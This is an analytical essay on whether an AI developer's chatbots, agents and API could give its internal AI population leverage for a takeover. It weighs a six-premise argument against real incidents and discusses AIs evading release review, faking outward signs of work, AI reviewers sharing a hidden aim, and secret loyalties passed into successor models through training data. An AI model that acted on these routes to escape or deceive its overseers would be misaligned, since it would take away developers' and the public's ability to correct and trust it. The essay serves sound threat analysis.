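# Whether an AI developer's assistants and agents would give its internal AIs leverage for a takeover

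## The argument and its premises

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and runs large AI models. Its own staff use the models to write code, run experiments and do office work. Everyone else uses them through the company's products, which include chatbots, agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and a paid service that lets other firms build the models into their own software. In writing on AI risk, an AI takeover is an event in which AI systems take power from humans against their will. Some arguments that a takeover could happen start with a very large number of AIs doing most of the work inside one developer. Those AIs would need a way to affect the world outside the company. Its products are an obvious candidate, because hundreds of millions of people already consult them and many businesses give them access to files and email.

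Whether the products would give a developer's internal AIs leverage is a narrower question than whether a takeover is likely. The AIs might have other routes to power even if the products didn't help them. They might also reach a billion people through the products and be unable to do much with that access.

### Models at work inside the developer

Researchers call a company's own use of its models internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and it finished a system called Voice Engine in late 2022 but kept it internal until early 2024. The primer lists AI systems as a possible group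 of users for internally deployed models, conceivably the only one.

We know how much of a developer's work AIs already do mostly from what the companies choose to announce. Stix and colleagues cite a press figure that Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was "now writing much of the code at Anthropic" and that models able to build their successors on their own might be one or two years off. But code is only part of a developer's work, and a model can write most of it without deciding anything. The claim that AIs will do most of the work across a whole company is still a forecast.

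The number of AIs is easier to reason about. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which the developer can load onto as many chips as it can get. Training the model takes far more computing power than running a copy. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, contains a rough calculation of how many copies could run. He supposed that training a human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to work at a person's level. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

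Both inputs are guesses about a system that nobody had built, and a tenfold error in the running cost alone would change the answer to 30 million or 3 billion. Amodei's estimate is lower, at millions of copies by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The gap hardly matters here, because even a few million fast workers would produce far more than a company's human staff could read. The phrase "internal AI population" covers all of these copies, whatever their jobs.

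### The products and their scale

A consumer assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions from whoever opens the app. An enterprise agent completes tasks inside an organization, using tools such as files, code, email or a browser. API (application programming interface) access lets another firm's software send text to the developer's model and use the reply, so someone typing into a shop's help window may be talking to OpenAI's model without knowing it.

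By OpenAI's own counts, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to a compilation of the company's disclosures by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 September 2026 that the number was 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). By 2 December the company claimed more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

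Other developers claim audiences of similar size. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, which collected these figures in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, warns against comparing them with ChatGPT's weekly figures. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in that month's total but in only one of the weekly totals.

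Business use is harder to count. OpenAI had more than two million business customers at the end of July 2026, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A token is a fragment of a word, so this is nearly two fragments a minute for every person alive. At that time, business customers supplied over 40% of the company's revenue. In *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), OpenAI also invites outside developers to offer their own software inside ChatGPT to all 1.2 billion users.

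The products have also started to act without being prompted. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. According to Mediasat, a dot runs continuously, monitors the user's connected email and calendar for changes, and browses the web on its own remote computer. With permission, it can sign in to the user's accounts using stored passwords. It can also make payments, but the user confirms each one. Dots are enabled by default in company workspaces on the Enterprise plan.

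A developer's user count can be a poor guide to how much customers pay for its AI. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed about 40 million customers, roughly a thirtieth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Yet according to Mediasat, its latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

### Reach, influence, dependence and control

This section distinguishes reach, influence, dependence and control. Reach is the number of people and systems a product touches. Influence is the change a product causes in what people believe or decide. Dependence is the loss a user or organization would suffer if the product disappeared, given how long it would take to replace. Control is the ability to make a person or system do something against the will of those entitled to decide.

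A weather app on 200 million phones has enormous reach. It also has some influence, since people move picnics indoors when it forecasts rain, and they would do the same for a false forecast until they saw the actual weather. Dependence is close to nil for most users, who could install another app in a minute, but a ferry company that had built its timetable around the app's data would face days of disruption if it lost that data. The app has no control over its users, because a forecast cannot force anyone to go anywhere.

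Almost every published figure about AI products measures reach. Showing influence also takes evidence that people change their minds, and showing dependence takes evidence about how long a replacement would take. Control requires some power to act, which agents can have. An agent signed in to someone's account could do something there that the owner would have refused. It would then have control in the strict sense, but only over that account and only until the owner noticed. Requiring the user to confirm each payment is meant to keep that decision with the user. A takeover argument that starts with a billion users and ends with power over them has to show where reach becomes influence, dependence and control.

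### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument from products runs as follows.

1. AIs do most of the work inside a developer, and they share an aim that the people overseeing them would reject.
2. Those AIs can alter the developer's products or direct what the products do.
3. The products can change what people believe, make users dependent, or act inside organizations.
4. The AIs can coordinate these effects so that they push toward one end.
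5. The effects last long enough to matter before anyone stops them.
6. Together they add up to power that the AIs could not get more easily in another way.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities, but a conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be fairly doubtful.

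Premise 1 combines several claims. AIs might do nearly all of a company's work without pursuing any goal that people there objected to. Researchers have seen models deceive and scheme in tests, where scheming means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", as Stix and colleagues define it. The cases so far came from controlled settings, and Stix and colleagues call some of them incompetent. Amodei takes the danger seriously but denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". The word "share" adds another claim. Copies of one model start from the same file and may have similar tendencies, but that doesn't mean they have a common plan. To agree on one, the copies would have to recognize and trust one another, and human overseers could also read any channel they used, or join it while posing as an AI.

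Premise 2 concerns access. The AIs might use it to change how the company trains the product model, change the model's instructions, or plant a secret loyalty, which is a hidden objective that favours a particular actor.

Premise 3 joins three claims with "or", so an objector who refutes one still has to answer the other two. Evidence for one claim also doesn't support the others. Experiments on persuasion, for example, bear on belief but not on whether a hospital could manage without its software for a month.

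Coordination (premise 4) would turn many small effects into a large one. If the product nudged a billion users in unrelated directions, the world would stay much as it was. But coordination also tends to leave the kind of pattern investigators look for, so a stronger case for premise 4 can easily mean a weaker one for premise 5.

Premise 6 is a comparison between the products and the other methods available to the AIs. AIs that already ran a rich company could trade, hire people, rent computers or break into other firms' systems. The products matter to a takeover only if they supply something those methods don't, or supply it sooner or with less risk of discovery. If they don't, a developer worried about takeover should spend its effort elsewhere.

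### What Karnofsky, Apollo Research and Amodei have claimed

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky sets superintelligence aside and bases his case on the number of AIs, each no cleverer than a skilled person. Several hundred million of them would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Humans could still switch off their servers, so he devotes an appendix to how the AIs might obtain an "AI headquarters", meaning property and machines safe from shutdown. They might use promises or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers in their own names. They might make money by trading. Or they might stay on the company's machines and fake the signs of ordinary work.

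None of those methods involves a chatbot or API. Karnofsky defines defeat as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes subtle manipulation. AI products have only a minor role in his argument. He expects society to adopt AIs widely, in corporate decisions, in vehicles and perhaps in military drones, though he adds that the danger does not strictly depend on this. Near the end of his scenario, AIs around the world side with the headquarters, and humans struggle to get any use out of their own servers and robots. That requires AIs belonging to many owners to act together, which is a much stronger assumption than one developer's AIs using that developer's products.

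The essay supports the numbers behind premise 1 of the argument from products. It also gives a reason to doubt premise 6, because if trading profits and some hired humans are enough for a takeover, the AIs have little reason to tamper with a product that a billion people look at every week.

The Apollo Research primer comes closer. Stix and colleagues imagine an AI assigned to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers trust it with more. When it runs into ethics reviews and legal checks, it learns that quietly working around them works to its advantage. Later it runs hidden research projects, one of which might be how to "get already externally deployed AI systems to share its values". The primer mentions premise 2 only briefly here and doesn't explain how the AI would do this.

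A footnote in the primer describes how an AI's power might grow unnoticed. The AI could make "thousands of simultaneous micro-optimizations across digital systems", gradually reshaping how people make decisions and how information flows, an effect the footnote likens to "social media on steroids". The footnote is about digital systems in general, but if the idea were applied to a developer's assistants and agents, it would support premises 3, 4 and 5, since no single change would look like an attack. However, the scenario is hypothetical, and the footnote gives no evidence that thousands of tiny changes would accumulate rather than be lost among the other influences on opinion.

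The primer's forecast also fits awkwardly with the argument from products. Stix and colleagues expect developers to release fewer of their best systems, to keep them from competitors. A developer that did this would have less outside leverage just as its internal AIs grew stronger. So far, ChatGPT's weekly users have instead grown from about 500 million in March 2025 to 1.2 billion. But a company can do both, selling a lesser model to a billion people and keeping the best one for itself.

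Only Amodei names products explicitly. Among the actors that might use AI to seize power, he ranks AI companies fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large datacentres. He concedes that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to write. AI companies lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, but he warns that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". He bases this partly on current reports of "AI psychosis" and of people attached to AI companions. He also extrapolates that an agent that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more than a chatbot does today.

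This warning is about misuse by the company, where the people in charge decide to use the product against its users. Amodei does not apply the warning to misaligned AIs in that passage. He discusses AIs that act on their own aims under a separate heading, autonomy risks, where influence operations are one of several means by which a hostile population of AIs might dominate the world.

Part of the warning about executives also applies to internal AIs. If a product can reshape users' opinions, it can do so whether executives or AIs direct it. But executives own the product and can tell staff to change it, while AIs without that authority would have to make the change unnoticed or persuade someone to approve it. On the other hand, executives who wanted to brainwash their customers would need engineers to make the changes, and engineers can refuse or go to the press. AIs that had already replaced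 those engineers would not face that obstacle.

### Limited and full dominance

How easily internal AIs could change a product unnoticed depends on how much control humans still have over the company. Under limited dominance, AIs do most of the developer's work, but humans still decide on releases and can stop them. Under full dominance, humans at the developer no longer effectively control what the company trains, releases or monitors.

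Humans at OpenAI could still block a model's release in late September 2026, when the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TVN24, the model had strayed too often from its instructions, had shown a tendency to deceive and had not always disclosed the steps it was taking. The decision kept the model from customers, but what such a model is allowed to do inside the company is a separate question.

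Which safeguards are reliable depends on whether the AIs' dominance is limited or full. A developer tests models before release, reviews changes to its code, monitors how its products behave and can withdraw a bad version. Under limited dominance, AIs with a hidden aim would have to get past all of these safeguards, and the people checking the results could compare one source against another. Under full dominance, the AIs run the tests, write the reviews and keep the logs. A dashboard might then show what Karnofsky calls "fakery", in which every outward sign shows the AIs helping the company. More safeguards of the same kind would not help, because the same AIs would run them too.

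Safeguards run by outsiders might keep working even if every check inside the developer failed, because the developer's AIs do not operate them. A bank keeps its own record of what an agent did in its systems and sets the agent's permissions. Regulators can run tests, rival developers can study a competitor's output, and journalists can ask users what the product told them. These safeguards might also fail, since an outsider who relies on the developer's logs or uses the developer's model to do the checking is less independent than they appear.

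The two conditions also affect which premises are hard to defend. Under limited dominance, the hard part is altering the products (premise 2). Under full dominance, altering them is almost effortless, but premise 6 becomes harder to defend because the AIs already control the company's money, computers and business relationships and have less need of its chatbot. An argument that assumes easy access to the products and also treats them as the AIs' best available tool has probably mixed up the two conditions.

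The border between them is also not sharp. Stix and colleagues worry that AI-driven research would replace one generation of models with the next so fast that people would have too little time to examine either. Humans in such a company might keep the formal right to veto a release while approving whatever summary the AIs had written for them. The AIs' dominance would then be limited formally, but whether it was limited in practice would depend on whether the people with the veto could still learn what the summary left out.

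## How a change inside the developer reaches its products

Premise 2 of the argument from products holds that a developer's internal AIs could alter its products or direct what they do. A chat reply depends on the model that writes it, but also on the instructions the developer puts before the user's message, its choice of which model answers, what it has the software look up first, and the program it maintains on the user's phone or computer. Staff can change any of these, and AIs doing the staff's work could in principle do the same.

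### Five layers of a product

The table gives the typical arrangement for each layer. The approval column is the least certain, because developers publish little about who approves changes smaller than a new model.

| Layer | What has to change | Time to take effect | Users it touches | Who normally approves it | Do API customers receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The numbers inside the model | Weeks or months to train, a day or two to release | Everyone whose requests go to that model | Research and safety staff, then whoever decides on launches | Only if the developer sells them the same version |
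| System prompt | A text of standing instructions | Minutes or hours | Everyone using that app or feature | Product engineers, through code review | Usually not, since they write their own |
| Choice of model | A setting that sends requests to one model or another | Minutes to days | Everyone on a given plan or default | Product managers | Usually not, since they name the model they want |
| Memory and retrieval | What the software looks up and adds to a request | Hours for a setting, weeks for a staged launch | Everyone with the feature switched on | Product and search engineers | Only if they use the developer's own search or memory tools |
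| Installed software | Program code on the user's machine | As soon as the program updates | Everyone who runs the program | Engineers, through code review and automated tests | Not through the API, but sometimes through toolkits |

Training changes a product most deeply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains ChatGPT. Staff take a model that can already write fluent text and train it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own replies to sample prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether users like it. Someone who changed how much a single signal counts could change how the finished model behaves everywhere, but couldn't predict exactly how.

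A developer can release a newly trained model in only some of its products. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o. A business that called GPT-4o through the API may therefore have been using a different version. In August 2026 OpenAI retuned another model for everyday chat but did not change the version used in its Work and Codex products, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

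A system prompt takes far less work to change, since it is ordinary text that the software sends to the model with each request. API customers write their own system prompts, but the developer may add text to them. In 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to test Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Every request carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

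OpenAI can affect most of ChatGPT's audience at once by changing the model that answers free users, because only about one user in twelve pays. It changed the model for its Free and Go plans three times in about twelve weeks. Both plans moved to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and then, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), to GPT-6 Luna on 7 October and a retuned GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. API customers would have had to request the new models, and many can stay on one fixed version.

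Defaults have a similar effect even when users can change them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code. The company later added notices showing users how to raise it, but most users kept the lower default, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

In retrieval, software finds web pages or documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Parikh's study suggests that retrieval can affect the answers as much as the model does. Through the APIs, his team asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US elections. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. When Parikh switched off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice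 in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, while OpenAI's model still picked the Democrat in 24. He suggested that Grok's preference came largely from its searches and sources, and OpenAI's from the model itself. The sample was small and the prompt required a single name, but the change in Grok's answers was large.

The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, although Parikh said the refusals did not hold up well. So a company's app can behave quite differently from its API.

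Retrieval can also put one person's opinions into the answers. In July 2025 Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's openly hostile article *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Memory similarly adds material, but from the user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT's newer automatic memory reached paying users in the United States first, in June 2026, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026).

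An agent such as Claude Code also includes a program on the customer's computer that selects what to send to the model. A new version of this program can change how the agent behaves even if the model stays the same. Attackers got into the networks of SolarWinds customers in 2020 through a software update.

### The GPT-4o flattery update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Infobae reported that one person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

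OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter its users. It had combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

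The update had gone through review. Automated tests looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

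Users, AI experts and former executives then complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI watched how people used the update for two days, and by Sunday knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model first and paying users later on Tuesday, Altman said in a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The flattering version was in use for about five days.

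Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat personality problems, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned a trial stage for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected few people to notice.

A change to one company's training procedure therefore altered the answers of a product with half a billion users within two days, and the release process did not stop it. This is good evidence for part of premise 2. But the flattery lasted less than a week because ordinary users could see it. AIs trying to use the product for their own plan would need an effect that users didn't notice and publicize.

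### The Grok instruction changes

Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions altered its answers on political subjects at least three times.

In February, Grok quickly toned down answers that named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to shield the two men and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a since-deleted post, apparently about this change, by the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed a change they thought would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it.

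The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to a company statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. When users told it that its answers were off topic, it apologized and then brought up the supposed genocide again. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day. xAI restored the earlier prompt and published its explanation within about two days.

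xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had circumvented it, the company said in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not name the person. It promised additional checks on employees' edits and a team working around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every alteration.

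The July incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an xAI update to software that feeds into the Grok bot brought back a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers experimented with the instructions until they found the lines responsible, then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company credited X's users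 with helping it find problems quickly.

Publishing the prompts in May had not prevented this. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness never appeared in xAI's published prompt history, and he recommended that the public copy update automatically. Even a complete copy would leave out the other layers. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but the tests could not confirm this.

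The May incident is the closest precedent for premise 2, because one person got around review and altered a widely used bot. The change was clumsy and likely to be noticed quickly, since the bot answered a question about baseball with a lecture on South Africa. Neither company has suggested that an AI chose any of these changes, so they are evidence of what access makes possible, but not of what internal AIs would want to do with it.

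### Slower cases from 2026

Subtler changes have taken longer to find. Besides lowering the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed after 34 days, Anthropic made two changes in spring 2026 that worsened Claude Code. On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness and odd decisions. The bug had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

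On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, which made the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Customers who called the API directly were unaffected, but the problems reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

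In an even slower case, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy. In training for that personality, a reward signal unintentionally favored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to replies without that personality, probably helped by OpenAI's practice of using some of a model's own output as training examples. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the habit too. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that discouraged mentioning such creatures.

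The goblins show that a small change in training can outlast the feature it was made for and puzzle a developer for months. A slight slant in how a model describes a politician would be harder to detect than goblins, which a developer can count by searching for one word. But OpenAI applied the reward to a single personality, and the habit still spread beyond it. If AIs tried to train a hidden objective into a product so that it appeared only in certain conversations, it could also spread to others, where someone might notice it.

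The harmful Grok update lasted 16 hours, the flattery about five days, the Claude Code bug 15 days and the goblins for months. Because this list includes only changes that somebody noticed, we can't use it to conclude that developers always find such changes eventually, or to estimate how long a well-hidden one would last.

### Release review as a safeguard

The natural objection to premise 2 is that no employee's change goes straight to a billion people. Developers test models, review code, try changes on a few users first, and often release them in stages. Each embarrassing incident has also led them to tighten this process. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would test every change to that product's system prompt separately on each model. It built tools to make such changes easier to audit, and promised trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the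 model less capable.

These safeguards are real, but a test catches only what its designers thought to measure, as the flattery update showed. Someone also has to act on the result. When OpenAI released the retuned GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, its own tests had shown that the model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six measures. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, had fallen from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, Infobae reported. The update's answers were shorter and less flattering, and it still made fewer factual errors than the August model, so OpenAI may well have made a sensible trade. But the people who decide on a release usually want to ship the product, and they will accept some bad results to do it.

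A more serious reply is that AIs increasingly do the reviewing. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (quoted by Stix and colleagues). Developers now also use AIs to check code and investigate failures. Automated reviewers were among those that missed the Claude Code bug. When Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it could see enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. OpenAI's researchers found the goblin reward by using Codex to compare training outputs.

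Using AI to review changes has probably improved review so far, since a newer model found a mistake that people had missed. But if the AI that reviews a change has the same hidden aim as the AI that wrote it, its approval is worthless. Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly use scheming AIs for its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. They recommend testing models for scheming before internal use, having a dedicated team and a board oversee that use, and limiting who may use the most capable systems and for what.

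Under limited dominance, some layers get more human scrutiny than others. A new model gets the most, from testers, safety staff and the people who approve the launch. A prompt edit gets less, but it is plain text that any colleague with access can read, and the developer can undo it within hours. So internal AIs could probably cause small or brief changes in a product. A large and lasting change would be much harder if humans keep some tests that the AIs do not run and an older version to go back to. OpenAI was able to end the flattery in a day because it still had the previous model.

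Under full dominance, only people outside the company would be left to object. In the worst of the 2025 cases, in which a bot praised Hitler, users and reporters helped expose the problem, and they would presumably complain if something similar happened again. But the people who fixed the problems in the 2025 cases worked for the developer. If AIs controlled the company, outsiders might see what was wrong with a product but find nobody inside willing to change it back. They would have to stop using it, or get a court or a government to step in.

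## Whether the internal AIs and the product models act as one

Even if a developer's internal AIs share an aim that their overseers would reject, the model that answers the public might have no part in it. This is the model separation objection, and it threatens both premise 2 and premise 4. The public model's billion conversations would do little to help the internal AIs carry out a plan if that model has no information about it and was trained to do something else.

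### The case for separation

When someone asks ChatGPT to check a lease, one copy of the model writes an answer and the session ends. Meanwhile, another copy, or a different model, may be rewriting test code for the developer's own staff. Neither receives the other's text unless somebody has built a connection between them, so the copy checking the lease has no access to the internal copy's conclusions, even if both have the same weights.

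Training can separate them further. Developers train a product model to be useful to whoever is asking, while an internal research model might have spent much of its training on long programming tasks. The product model might not share any odd aim the research model picked up there. They also have different opportunities to act. An agent with access to the company's code could conceivably do something toward a takeover immediately, but a chatbot reviewing a user's lease can't contribute unless it knows of a plan that its work on the lease could advance.

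So it would be a mistake to add the two populations together. The internal AIs have access to the developer's systems but don't serve the public, and the model that does serve the public has no plan for a takeover. This is a strong objection to the view that every copy of every model belongs to one conspiracy. How strongly it counts against premise 2, which requires only that internal AIs can alter or direct the products, depends on how closely the two models are related.

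### Four ways the models can be related

The internal AIs and the product models are most closely related when one model does both jobs with broadly the same safeguards. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable released model and also the one its staff used most. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company deployed it internally before releasing it, and expected its users to include the general public, major governments and large technology companies, including some rival AI developers. The argument that the internal and product copies would act together requires few assumptions about their aims in this case, because a tendency in the model's weights is present wherever the model runs. It still requires an explanation of how the copies talking to customers would learn what to do. Using the same model for both jobs also makes deception harder to hide, because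 outsiders are constantly questioning the model that works inside the company. A customer who catches it lying has learned something about the internal AIs as well.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, and Anthropic (2026) used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has automatic filters that block certain requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1, which has some of those filters relaxed, and Anthropic's staff have used it too. The argument depends on the same conditions as it did for Opus 4.6, but the model must also be able to pursue its aim in conversations that the filters let through. That would be hard if the aim involved breaking into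 computers, but easy if it involved giving slanted advice about which law to support. Anthropic designed the filters to stop people from misusing the model, so they are poorly suited to catching a model with an aim of its own.

A third possibility is that the public gets a sibling of the internal AI, a different model that the same company trained by similar methods. Siblings often resemble each other. Anthropic counts a new model's continuity with earlier ones as evidence that it is safe, and if good habits carry over, bad ones might as well. Some habits can pass directly from model to model. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. But siblings also differ. When Anthropic told models that they were grading their own work, Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest preference for that work in ambiguous cases, while Opus 4.5 and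 Opus 4.6 showed practically none. The argument that the internal AI and the product model would act as one therefore needs evidence that the particular aim comes from something both share, such as training data.

The most distant relation is between the product models and an internal model that has no customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system that it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

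Model 2 can affect the public only indirectly, such as through product code, a system prompt or the training of a model that customers use. Anyone making the argument has to show that one of those links exists and explain why people wouldn't catch Model 2's influence there. "Data generation" is the most suggestive item in the disclosure, because Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models. Neither statement establishes that Model 2 generated any of that data.

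A company can have several of these arrangements at once. In the summer of 2026, the AIs Anthropic used internally included Mythos 5, whose weights also ran behind a public product, and Model 2, whose weights did not. Anyone who treats "the internal AIs" as one group has to explain why those two would share an aim before asking whether either shares one with Fable.

### How an aim could reach the next product

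A product model can help carry out a plan without sharing its goal. In May 2025, someone edited Grok's instructions and Grok followed them, without anyone having to give it a new purpose. Newer models also follow some instructions they arguably shouldn't. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. That condition matters because a model that weighs harm may refuse the most harmful instructions, whoever writes them.

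Training could go further and give the product model the aim itself, as a secret loyalty that the model conceals by behaving normally. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe secret loyalties as a distinct danger, though they are mainly concerned with human leaders. A president or chief executive might arrange for AIs that seem to serve an institution to serve him instead. He could then attempt a coup without persuading many soldiers or officials to join.

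If internal AIs took the leader's place, those that already prepare the training data wouldn't have to recruit an engineer to tamper with it. But a model can learn to recognize a particular leader's name and interests, whereas "the AIs at the developer" are many copies that the company keeps replacing. A general aim, such as keeping the developer's AIs running, therefore seems easier to pass on than loyalty to particular models, which the company may retire before the product launches.

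Anthropic has considered this route for its own systems. Opus 4.6 generated data inside the company, so it might in principle have used that data to make its successors pursue a bad goal in certain circumstances. Anthropic thought this unlikely, mainly because it had seen essentially no sign of a motive. It also ran automatic filters over much of its training data, had staff spot-check it, and expected future audits to be better than current ones. It didn't think the data checks were enough to rule out the risk.

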